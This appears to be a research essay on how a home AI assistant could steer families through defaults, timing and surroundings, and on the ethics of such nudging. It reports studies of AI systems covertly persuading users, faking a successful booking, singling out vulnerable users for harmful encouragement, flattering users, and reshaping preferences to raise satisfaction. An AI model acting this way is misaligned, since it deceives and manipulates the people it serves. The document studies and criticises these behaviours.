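Personalisation and conversation, two things an AI adds to an ordinary nudge, don't always help. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written political messages changed people's attitudes, but found no evidence that tailoring the message or letting people discuss it with the AI achieved much more than one generic message.

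Sometimes an influence has the opposite of its intended effect, as music did in one of the two casino designs. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* compared interventions in 63 countries and reports that correcting people's beliefs about what others think left their own views unchanged and reduced the effort they put into a tree-planting task. An operator that combined four influences at random could easily include one that reduced its sales.

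### Experts' forecasts

Large trials give regulators little reason to expect that behavioural scientists can predict a system's effect from its design. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a "megastudy" as a field experiment that tests many treatments at once on one large sample, with the same measured outcome. The best-known example, *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), tested ways to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more.

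During the four-week programme, 45% of the interventions significantly increased gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful intervention paid people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout, so it was partly an incentive. Only 8% of the 53 interventions, or about four, had a measurable effect after the programme ended, and one or two would be expected by chance alone.

The forecasts were poor. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022) quotes the finding that predictions were 9.1 times too optimistic and did not correlate robustly with the results. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that 90 practitioners did no better than a model that assumed none of the 53 nudges would have any effect.

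DellaVigna and Linos report in *RCTs to Scale* that most forecasters overestimated the nudge units' results, but people who worked on nudges professionally were almost exactly right on average. Experience may teach people how small the typical effect is without teaching them which nudge will work best. An operator can run a test instead of relying on forecasts, but a regulator or a family with only a description of the system can't.

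### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides some of the best evidence against alarm. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

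The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The chatbot had few chances to make its argument about basic income. The topic came up in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, although Velez and colleagues had chosen it because it connects to everyday matters like jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument.

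The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who had one because of the instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give the fewest, but changed their minds no more. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it had time to fade.

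People in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They also said they were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else during the experiment.

### Why dinner may differ from an opinion

An assistant that handles food can try to influence a family's choice every evening, and its influence only has to last until someone agrees to a meal, whereas a change of opinion has to last until the survey. The chatbot also argued against what people already believed, while a household assistant can steer a family towards food they already like. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they knew about the nudge.

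The chatbot also could influence people only through words. It could not set a default, because opinions have no default option, and it did not control the room. The experiment is therefore good evidence about covert influence through conversation, but weak evidence about the other methods a household assistant could use.

Steering may also create habits that last after it stops. A family that has had curry on ten Tuesdays, for example, may order it on the eleventh without any steering. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, when electricity companies stopped sending households reports on their energy use, the savings shrank by only 10 to 20% a year. At that rate, half the effect would remain after three to seven years. Habits depend on cues in the surroundings, and a system that runs the home could keep those cues in place.

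But purchases also give people feedback that opinions don't. They spend money, they may dislike the food, and someone in the household may be tired of curry. Dinner prompts might also become less effective over time, as the walking prompts in HeartSteps did. It isn't obvious which of these effects would be strongest.

### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher could answer most of these questions with a factorial experiment, in which each kind of control is either neutral or steering and every combination occurs. Four kinds of control give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groups.

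| Kind of control | Neutral version | Steering version |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Nothing scheduled | The operator's dinner arrives unless someone cancels |
| Option set | Five suitable meals chosen at random | Five meals that pay the highest commission |
| Timing | A random moment between five and eight | The moment when this family most often says yes |
| Staging | The light and warmth the family has set | The settings that have gone with the most orders |

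As in the chatbot experiment, families would use the assistant for four weeks before anything changed. The researchers would then sort similar families into blocks and randomise within each block, so that the groups started out alike. After eight weeks of steering, they would switch it off and observe the families for another eight weeks to see whether any habits remained.

With 8,000 households, each group has 500. If the standard deviation in how often families order is 16 percentage points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 points between the group with all four kinds of steering and the group with none. That is enough to distinguish 34% from 30%, and easily enough to distinguish 48% from 68%. Because every group helps to estimate the effect of every kind of steering, the experiment could also detect an average effect of one point for any single kind.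 But it could detect an interaction between two kinds only if the interaction reached about two points. Detecting a one-point interaction would take 32,000 households.

A seventeenth group should get an assistant that chooses its own combination of steering each evening and learns from the answers, because fixed steering would understate what a learning system could do. If this assistant is much more effective than one that always uses all four kinds of steering, adapting to people's answers matters more than the number of controls.

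Participants would have to agree beforehand to an assistant that might try to influence what they choose for dinner, which could make them warier than ordinary customers. Velez and colleagues had the same problem because their participants knew they were in a study.

Counting orders would show how well the steering works for the operator, but not whether it harms the family. To check for harm, the assistant should show families every available meal on a few randomly chosen evenings, before the order goes out and with nothing preselected, and ask them to pick one at no extra cost. If families in the steered groups usually pick the dinner they were about to get, the operator has mostly sold them something they wanted. If they often pick a different one, the gap between the two choices measures how far the assistant has moved them from what they would have chosen themselves.

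## What people can no longer check when everything comes from one source

Even if combining the four kinds of control makes each one little stronger, it could still leave people worse off. A family choosing a restaurant can usually compare its advert with some reviews and a neighbour's opinion. Each may be biased, but seldom in the same way. If one assistant suggests the restaurant, reads out the reviews and asks afterwards whether everyone enjoyed the meal, the operator's goal can affect all three, and the family has little else to compare them with.

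### Persuading a perfectly rational buyer

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can benefit from controlling someone's information even when that person reasons perfectly and knows the persuader's motives. Their main example is a prosecutor who decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call before a judge, but the same math applies to a shop.

Suppose 30% of products suit a buyer, but the buyer can't tell which ones and buys only when at least 50% confident that a product is suitable. Without advice, the buyer never buys. If a recommender always reveals whether a product is suitable, the buyer buys 30% of the time.

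A recommender that earns money on every sale can sell more by being vague. If 30 of 100 products are suitable, it can praise those 30 and 30 of the other 70, so that a praised product has a 50% chance of being suitable. That is just enough to persuade the buyer, so the buyer buys 60% of the time.

The buyer knows this rule and still follows the advice, because praise raises the chance that a product is suitable from 30% to 50%. But following the advice leads to no more right decisions than ignoring it and buying nothing. A buyer who buys nothing is right about the 70 unsuitable products, while one who follows the advice is right about the 30 suitable products and the 40 that went unpraised, which is also 70. With full information, the buyer would be right about all 100.

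As long as the buyer would not buy without advice, the most the recommender can achieve is

share of products sold = share that are suitable / confidence the buyer requires.

A choosier buyer who requires 75% confidence buys 40% of the time, and the recommender can praise only one in seven unsuitable products. If hunger lowers the required confidence to 40%, the buyer may buy up to 75% of the time. A system that controls both the advice and its timing could therefore wait until the buyer is hungrier and then praise more unsuitable products.

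The model assumes that the buyer knows the recommender's rule and that the recommender sticks to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable for, say, a rating agency with a fixed scoring procedure. A household assistant's software may also follow a fixed rule, but customers can't see it and the company can change it overnight. Customers who trusted the assistant too much might buy more than 60% of the time, at least until they had made enough bad purchases to trust it less.

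In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye tested the theory in a laboratory and found strong support for it. People in the persuader's role chose vague signals, and the people they advised went along.

### When a second source helps

If a second source reveals exactly which products are suitable, sales fall back to 30%, whatever the recommender does. An imperfect source can have the same effect. Suppose the buyer also reads reviews that are right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the recommender's. A praised product with a bad review then has only a 20% chance of being suitable, so the buyer doesn't buy it, and sales again fall to 30%. Even the best rule the recommender could design around the reviews would sell only about 43% of the time.

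A second source can add to what the first has revealed but can't take it back. Competition therefore tends to bring out more information when at least one source gains from revealing it. For example, a rival shop has a strong incentive to point out which of the products the first shop praised are unsuitable. If the two shops' interests are directly opposed and both can find out everything, the buyer becomes fully informed. In Wu and Ye's experiment, two competing persuaders who spoke in turn revealed more in total than a single persuader did.

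*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models sellers who each decide how much to reveal about their own product. Each reveals more as the number of sellers grows, but full disclosure occurs only in the limit of infinitely many sellers.

Competition between sources doesn't help buyers check a recommendation if the sources have the same incentives. Two delivery apps that earn the same commission on a curry both gain from praising it, and neither gains from pointing out that it usually arrives cold. Competition also doesn't help much if both apps rely on the same faulty reviews. The buyer has to hear from the second source directly, because if the household assistant summarises the reviews, its operator can make the summary as vague as the recommendation. Buyers also won't look up reviews of a restaurant that was left off the shortlist.

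### Influences that don't look like messages

People can weigh advice only if they recognise it as advice, and they often recognise it in a default. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) asked some people to imagine setting a policy on organ donation. Those who favoured donation were more likely to make it the default. Other people, who were told only what the default was, took a donation default as a sign that whoever set it favoured donation.

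Someone who reads a default as advice can discount it, for instance after learning that the adviser earns a commission. But a warm room or an empty cupboard doesn't look like advice. The cupboard looks the same whether the children ate the biscuits, the shop ran out, or the assistant decided not to order any, and only the last of these reflects the operator's goal.

People are often poor at identifying what in their surroundings has influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked passers-by to pick the best. About 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. The shoppers who heard French or German music also seldom thought it had affected their choice of wine. But the stockings were identical and the wines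 similar, so these people had little to lose by following an irrelevant cue. They might have noticed an influence that pushed them towards something they disliked.

People can also overlook an influence that is in plain view. In Li and Yin's *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants judged, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI gave them its prediction and an explanation of how much each fact about the person contributed to it. Li and Yin trained a model on the decisions of 272 people across four such tasks and used it to rewrite the explanations so that new participants would, for example, underestimate women's incomes. They did not change the AI's predictions, and the new explanations still had to support those predictions.

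The altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, and people generally noticed nothing odd about them. When Li and Yin used the same method to help participants, the participants' decisions became more accurate in most of the tasks. The experiment shows that software can learn how people respond to the material around a recommendation and then change that material without changing the recommendation. The experiment took place on a screen, so it can't show how often people would notice that an AI had arranged a room.

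Joint control also makes it harder for a family to test what influences them. Suppose they suspect that dim kitchen lights make them order more food, so they keep the lights bright for two weeks. If the assistant learns from their answers, it may start asking when they are more likely to say yes, or suggesting more tempting meals. Their orders would then stay the same, and they would wrongly conclude that the lights never mattered.

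### Satisfying people by changing what they want

A company might reasonably judge its assistant by customer satisfaction. The assistant could raise satisfaction by finding families better dinners, or by getting them used to the dinners that are easiest to supply.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Because its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, the assistant soothes her worries about her health, which satisfies her more in the long run than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food regularly and is sincerely content, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

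In the usual mathematical description of such a system, a fixed reward function scores each of the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can change. If each action counts as the person judges it at the time, the AI maximises

R(action 1, judged by θ₁) + R(action 2, judged by θ₂) + …

In the paper's simplest example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. His total score is positive by the third theory, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

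Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon reliably removes an AI's incentive to influence people. An assistant that plans only one step ahead, and is scored on tonight's dinner alone, has no incentive to cultivate a taste for curry. But a short horizon also hides delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement today but erodes trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it.

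They also compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count and find flaws in all of them. The table applies five of the eight to Alice.

| Whose judgement counts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Alice's at each moment | The assistant soothes her worries, because her later satisfaction outweighs her early objections |
| Alice's at the start | It refuses fast food for good, even if she has sound reasons for changing her mind |
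| Alice's at the end | It can change her wishes in any way that leaves her content |
| The judgement she would have developed without the assistant | It can't help her form better habits than she would have formed anyway |
| Every judgement she might come to hold | It may have to do nothing, because some possible Alice would object to anything else |

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), proposes a way to measure such changes. It compares how much people value what they choose with how much they would have valued it if their tastes had developed without the system's influence:

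shift = value to the person now − value to the person they would otherwise have become.

For example, if a family rates curry at 9 out of 10 after a year with the assistant, and similar families with a neutral assistant rate it at 6, the shift is 3. For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest approximating the neutral case with a system that recommends items at random. In their experiments with simulated users, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove most users' tastes to the same point, and a short-sighted one did so less strongly. Penalising the shift reduced the problem and still kept users engaged. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much of this unwanted influence occurs in practice.

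A large shift in preferences is not always bad. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence that people form preferences partly by acting on them. For example, after choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more, especially if they were unsure at first. Schools and public health campaigns also change what people want, and most people approve. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to govern how preferences change, partly by asking whether people endorse the changes on reflection. That is sensible, but it wouldn't settle Alice's case, because by the end she endorses the change.

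### Training on approval

Experiments show that a language model can learn to mislead users about things they can't check, without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Admitting the error got bad ratings, so the model learned to pretend that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of travelling by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

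In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users would give good ratings for harmful encouragement. It learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, gave them that encouragement, and treated the others properly. Someone who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Filtering out problematic conversations during training helped in some settings, but in others it led the model to manipulate users more subtly. The users were simulated, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, which made them easier to identify than they would be in real life.

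A milder version of the problem has occurred in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training and changed memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its automated tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it.

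People may like an AI assistant that makes them slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which most of the 1,364 American participants regularly discussed personal matters with an AI. Those with a sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family. Yet when another 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that chose its assistant by popularity would therefore have picked the one that slightly lowered people's satisfaction with their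 other interactions.

Talking to an AI can also change whom people want to talk to next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The shift also occurred among people who had initially wanted a human.

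Shi and colleagues measured that preference immediately afterwards, and a stranger typing messages is a weak substitute for a friend. But in their 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations with ChatGPT about personal subjects also shifted preferences away from humans and towards AI. If the same happens with everyday advice, people who use an assistant a lot will consult fewer independent sources, even though those sources are still available.

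Some evidence suggests that preferences are stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. But people rereading their own words may be inclined to agree with them, and an opinion about how AI should behave may be steadier than a taste in food.

### One update, many homes

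A fault in a centrally controlled system can affect many more people at once than a bad shop assistant, who misleads only the people who come into the shop. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Xcel's thermostat lockout reached about 22,000 customers in one afternoon.

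Suppose ten million homes each have an independent adviser with a 1% chance of giving seriously bad advice on any given day. About 100,000 homes get bad advice every day. If all ten million use the same system, with the same 1% chance of failing, everybody gets bad advice about one day in a hundred and nobody does on the other days. The average number of homes getting bad advice is the same, but the shared failure can do damage that scattered failures can't. For example, a restaurant can survive losing 1% of its usual customers each day, but it may not survive a week in which every assistant in town leaves it off the list.

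Shared influence also makes the neighbours' choices unreliable as a check. A family that sees everyone on the street ordering from the same chain may take this as evidence that the food is good. But if one operator steers the whole street, those orders are no more informative than the assistant's own recommendation.

One advantage of central control is that many people can notice the same fault, and the company can correct it for everyone in a day, as OpenAI did. Nobody could retrain ten million independent advisers that quickly. This works best for obvious faults such as gross flattery. But users might never complain about a slight preference for restaurants that pay a higher commission, and the operator would have no reason to regard it as a fault.

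### Visitors, phones and rival assistants

A household assistant can't cut a family off from other sources of information. A visitor may remark that they eat a lot of curry, and anyone with a phone can look up other restaurants. The people who used the sycophantic AI for three weeks spent as much time with others as those who used the neutral one, so they didn't lose access to other opinions. But a phone is not always an independent source, since Google's Gemini, for example, runs on both phones and home speakers. Most families, like the electricity customers in Sacramento, will also not investigate a choice that costs them a few cents.

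Even occasional checks could reveal a lot. Suppose a family asks a knowledgeable friend about five products that the recommender in the shop example has praised. Half of all praised products are unsuitable, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the five is. Learning this wouldn't by itself stop the family buying, since the buyer in the example already knew the rule and bought anyway, but it could persuade them to switch to a rival.

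It is hard to tell a recommender's bias from honest error. A recommender that made honest mistakes would sometimes fail to praise a suitable product, whereas one that maximised sales never would. Telling them apart requires examining products that the recommender did not praise, which customers rarely try.

In the most hopeful case, one loyal assistant could protect a family from many manipulative sellers. It could compare 50 listings without getting tired, ignore an offer that expires in five minutes and click through all six steps of a cancellation. People already face dozens of companies with their own tactics, so a single source on their side might leave them better informed than they are now. Whether operators owe their customers this loyalty is partly an ethical question.

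A loyal assistant wouldn't be enough, because sellers can adapt to it. Frey and Ethayarajh measured a rise in how much Etsy listings reveal about an AI agent's decisions. The rise faded during the following year, then resumed in late 2024, when ChatGPT gained the ability to search live listings. They point out that testing a model once can't capture this, because sellers keep changing their listings after the model's release. A second assistant, from a different company and built on a different model, could give a family some protection by checking its larger purchases. Like the reviews in the shop example, the second assistant could make many mistakes and still help, as long as they weren't the same ones the first assistant made.

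## Which ethical norms should govern options arranged by an AI

Some dinner has to come first on the household assistant's list, and the kitchen has to be at some temperature even when nobody has chosen one. Sunstein argues from facts like these that objecting to nudges in general has little point. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, quotes his claim that "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable".

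Sunstein accepts some nudges but rules out those with illegitimate ends, such as helping powerful private groups, and he expects public officials to be open about what they do. His argument is most convincing for defaults. A pension scheme can enrol new employees unless they object, leave them out unless they ask to join, or make them choose before they can continue. Only the last has no default, and having to decide about every lamp and packet of rice at home would be exhausting.

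Koralus objects that Sunstein counts too many things as choice architecture, including a gust of wind and a full moon. The layout of many old cities developed gradually, without a planner, and it would be odd to call that process urban planning. A street that bends around an old well is different from one that somebody bent to lead people past a shop.

The household assistant's operator has to arrange the options and surroundings somehow, but that doesn't justify making the arrangement deliberate, personalised or subject to one company's control. The operator could decide which dinner to list first by drawing lots or asking the family, instead of choosing the one that pays the highest commission. It doesn't have to work out what this particular family finds hard to refuse, and one company doesn't have to run the menu, the lights and the timing together.

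### Publicity

Thaler and Sunstein proposed a safeguard called the publicity principle, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls. Under it, a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. A company could follow the same rule. The household assistant's operator could readily announce that the assistant heats the kitchen before people get home, but would find it harder to announce that the assistant asks about dinner at half past five because hungrier people order more.

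The rule works only if the operator expects people to object. A company might describe the same practice as "offers at the moments that matter to you" and feel no embarrassment.

The specificity of the disclosure also matters. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, draws on the philosopher Luc Bovens's distinction between disclosing that an institution uses a kind of nudge and letting people recognise each instance of it. A sentence in the terms of service would achieve the first. For the second, if an AI used the kitchen lamps to help sell dinner, a watchful person in the kitchen would have to be able to tell.

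Personalisation makes public debate about nudges harder. Everyone in the cafeteria can see and debate where the fruit is placed, but Koralus points out that people who each receive different nudges have no shared experience to discuss. They may share only a general warning that the system contains nudges, which he expects to be about as useful as a cookie banner. An operator could do better by publishing its system's goal, the payments it receives and how much the steering changes what people buy. Neighbours could then discuss the same information even if the system had arranged their kitchens differently.

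### Whether disclosed defaults still work

Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark", so openness would make them less effective. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with hypothetical instructions for end-of-life medical care. The form had answers already ticked that favoured either prolonging life or relieving discomfort. Some people learned about the defaults before filling in the form and others only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked.

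The table gives the share of answers that favoured comfort, averaged across five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| Form | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, after learning about the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

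The warning may have weakened the default's effect, but it didn't eliminate it. With the warning, the gap was statistically significant for the average but for only one of the five treatments. The warning also explained that other participants had the opposite default, so people had little reason to read theirs as advice. When the form asked about the general goal of care, more than three quarters chose comfort whatever the default was. People who already know what they want may be hard to influence with a default, whether or not they are warned about it.

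In a laboratory experiment by Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), people could give some of a real €10 payment to reduce carbon emissions. A default of €8 raised contributions, and telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference.

Later work mostly agrees. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. But this difference is not robust, since two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, a third raised it to 0.40, and it disappeared in the studies that also had a group with no nudge. About 88% of the results concern defaults, and only two come from experiments in ordinary settings, so they provide very little evidence about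 lighting or timing.

Some disclosures may even strengthen a default, as Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2019) report in *Transparency effects on policy compliance*. But Michaelsen warns that many of these disclosure experiments asked people to do the researchers a favour, such as answering extra questions without pay. A participant who depends on researchers for work could easily read the disclosure as a request.

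Many people also don't take in the disclosure. Michaelsen cites several studies in which about half or fewer of the participants could correctly answer a simple question about it. In another pair of experiments, about a third noticed that an option was already selected, and telling participants about it raised that share only to almost 60%.

If a default influences people about as much after disclosure as before, an honest operator loses little by disclosing it, but disclosure also does little to protect people from a dishonest operator. Michaelsen reports an encouraging exception. In a hypothetical choice of apartment features, disclosure made people less likely to accept luxury extras that were included by default, but not environmentally friendly ones. Perhaps people resist when they learn that a default serves the seller. If so, telling a family "this restaurant pays us 15%" would protect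 them better than telling them "this is a default".

David Hagmann, one of Loewenstein's co-authors, set a similar limit. Carnegie Mellon University quotes him as saying that nudges can avoid ethical concerns only if the default is actually best for the individual.

### Benefit as the person would judge it

One possible norm is Thaler and Sunstein's original test, whether people end up better off as judged by themselves. Its advantage is that it depends on what happens to people. An assistant passes if it leaves meat dishes off the list for a family's vegetarian daughter, even if nobody has read a disclosure, but it fails if it steers the family to a worse dinner to earn a commission, however openly it does so.

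A nudge can also work on average but fail many individuals. Koralus cites research by Allcott and colleagues on warning labels for sugary drinks. The labels had little effect on people with poor self-control, whom they were mainly meant to help, and more effect on everyone else, who disliked them. Sunstein suggests that AI could solve this by personalising the nudge, which is probably the best argument for letting an AI arrange the options.

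But the machine would have to know what each person would choose on reflection. The family's past orders are poor evidence if the assistant steered them, and the family's tastes may have shifted under its influence. Koralus proposes asking whether a decision would stay the same after the person considered the questions they think relevant. Someone who has stocked the fridge with care can eat whatever is in it, because they would probably make the same choice after thinking about it. Someone in a hurry might be about to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which they would also choose with more time. Then a banner shows them what is most popular today, and they order that instead because they are afraid of missing out, which they wouldn't accept as a good reason if they stopped to think.

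The banner fails this test even though it is true and easy to ignore. But applying the test takes time, and the family uses an assistant partly to avoid thinking about dinner. The test may work better for auditors, who could question a sample of customers, than for customers who would have to apply it every evening.

### Easy resistance

In *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013), the philosopher Yashar Saghai was more concerned with control than with benefit. On his account, an influence leaves people free if they can easily resist it. They have to be able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it triggers, without circumstances that make either hard.

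Saghai's conditions are stricter than requiring a one-click override. A spoken suggestion of curry easily meets them. The warm kitchen probably fails the first condition, since a person can't resist an influence they can't notice. Waiting until people are hungrier may fail the last. The norm still allows many helpful defaults, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which dinner is best for the family.

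The norm that nudges should be easy to resist is less useful when a system nudges people repeatedly. Mills and Sætra worry that an automated choice architect can react so quickly that people can't escape being nudged, even if they can refuse each nudge. If a person has a 90% chance of resisting each nudge, and the nudges are independent, their chance of resisting ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A test for easy resistance should therefore cover an evening or a month as well as a single prompt.

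People can also lose money through influences they could easily have resisted. The customers in Sacramento could have left their electricity plan with a text message, but most never looked into it.

### Manipulation

Most people would say that an assistant shouldn't manipulate them, but philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) summarises three accounts from Robert Noggle. Manipulation might consist in bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking them into a mistaken belief or other faulty state of mind, or pressuring them without coercing them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) instead emphasise that the influence is hidden. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice, and argues for a right not to be manipulated.

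The accounts give different verdicts on the household assistant. If it falsely says that the curry has nearly sold out, that is trickery. If it asks about dinner four times in an evening, that is pressure, although it is done openly. If it warms the kitchen because people tend to order more when it is warm, that is a hidden influence that bypasses reasoning, but it doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. A cautious operator could avoid all three, but it would then have to give up some kinds of influence that people accept from each other. A host who dims the lights before dinner, for example, also influences the guests without telling them.

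A norm against manipulation explains an objection that a test of benefit misses. A family might be annoyed to learn that the assistant had tricked them into eating a dinner they enjoyed. They could reasonably feel that the decision was theirs to make, even if they would have chosen the same dinner.

Learning systems create a further difficulty because many people think of manipulation as intentional. The algorithm that learned to wait until half past five had no concept of hunger, and perhaps nobody at the company knew what it had learned. The effect on the person in the kitchen is the same as if someone had planned it. It seems better to ask what the system does to people and then, separately, who should be held responsible.

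### Who answers for an automated nudge

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns from experience, its builders may be unable to predict or control what it does, so blaming them seems unfair. Mills and Sætra reject this conclusion for nudges, using the example of a restaurant.

At first, a restaurant's staff arrange the menu to increase profits. Then they put it in an app that switches from a daytime to an evening menu at five o'clock. Nobody would say that the switch made them less responsible for the arrangement. Finally, the company has a learning system arrange the menu differently for each customer to maximise long-term profit, and nobody can explain why a particular customer sees a particular menu.

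Mills and Sætra argue that people still make the decisions that matter. People write the program, choose where to use it, tell it what to maximise, decide which parts of the menu it can change, and shape the data it learns from. This argument is persuasive because a company that can't predict each menu can still test what its system tends to do, and can stop using it if the results are bad.

Their argument is less helpful for deciding who is responsible. In a home, one company may write the software, another may supply the language model, a restaurant may pay for the recommendation, and one resident may have switched the assistant on. The operator seems the best candidate for most of the responsibility because it sets the goal and can change it more easily than anyone else.

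Mills and Sætra also suggest that designers ask themselves whether they could predict and explain how a randomly chosen person will be nudged, whether that person could really go their own way, and what that person could do if they had a complaint. For many learning systems, the answer to the first question would be no. Mills and Sætra also anticipate the excuse that dissatisfied customers should have ignored the nudge, but this excuse is weak if another nudge follows immediately.

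### Freedom from unchecked power

The norms so far concern what the assistant does, but the political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to worry even about an assistant that behaves perfectly. Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave's treatment depends on the master staying kind.

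A company that controls a thermostat resembles a slave owner in one small respect, though equating the two would be absurd: it can take away a freedom whenever it chooses. Xcel's customers could override their thermostats for six years, until the company blocked them from doing so one afternoon. A family whose assistant serves them well has the same problem if the operator can change the assistant's goal overnight. Pettit's norm would require checks on the operator, such as outside inspection, wall controls that work without the operator's servers, and a practical way to move to a competitor and keep the heating schedule.

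The norm explains well why joint control matters, even though nobody has shown that joint control makes steering more effective. A family can replace a bad menu app in a minute but has much less power against a company that also runs the locks and the boiler. However, almost every modern device receives updates from its maker, so a strict version of the norm would rule out most of the devices people own. The norm also doesn't help decide which dinner an AI should mention first.

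### Loyalty and who gets paid

People already rely on experts whose work they can't check, such as doctors and lawyers, and expect them to put the client's interests first. A loyal household assistant could freely use defaults, shortlists and good timing, as long as it did so for the family's benefit. This would preserve most of the assistant's usefulness. Koralus adds that loyalty would probably limit paternalism too. Few people would buy an assistant that put a gruesome warning on a fizzy drink, as a health agency may.

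An assistant meant to be loyal to its client may serve a family whose members want different things. One parent may want fewer takeaways while the teenagers want more, and the person who pays for the assistant may not be the one who cooks. Loyalty to the account holder could become another way for one resident to control the others. Loyalty is also hard to verify from outside, since a disloyal assistant could give nearly as good advice most of the time.

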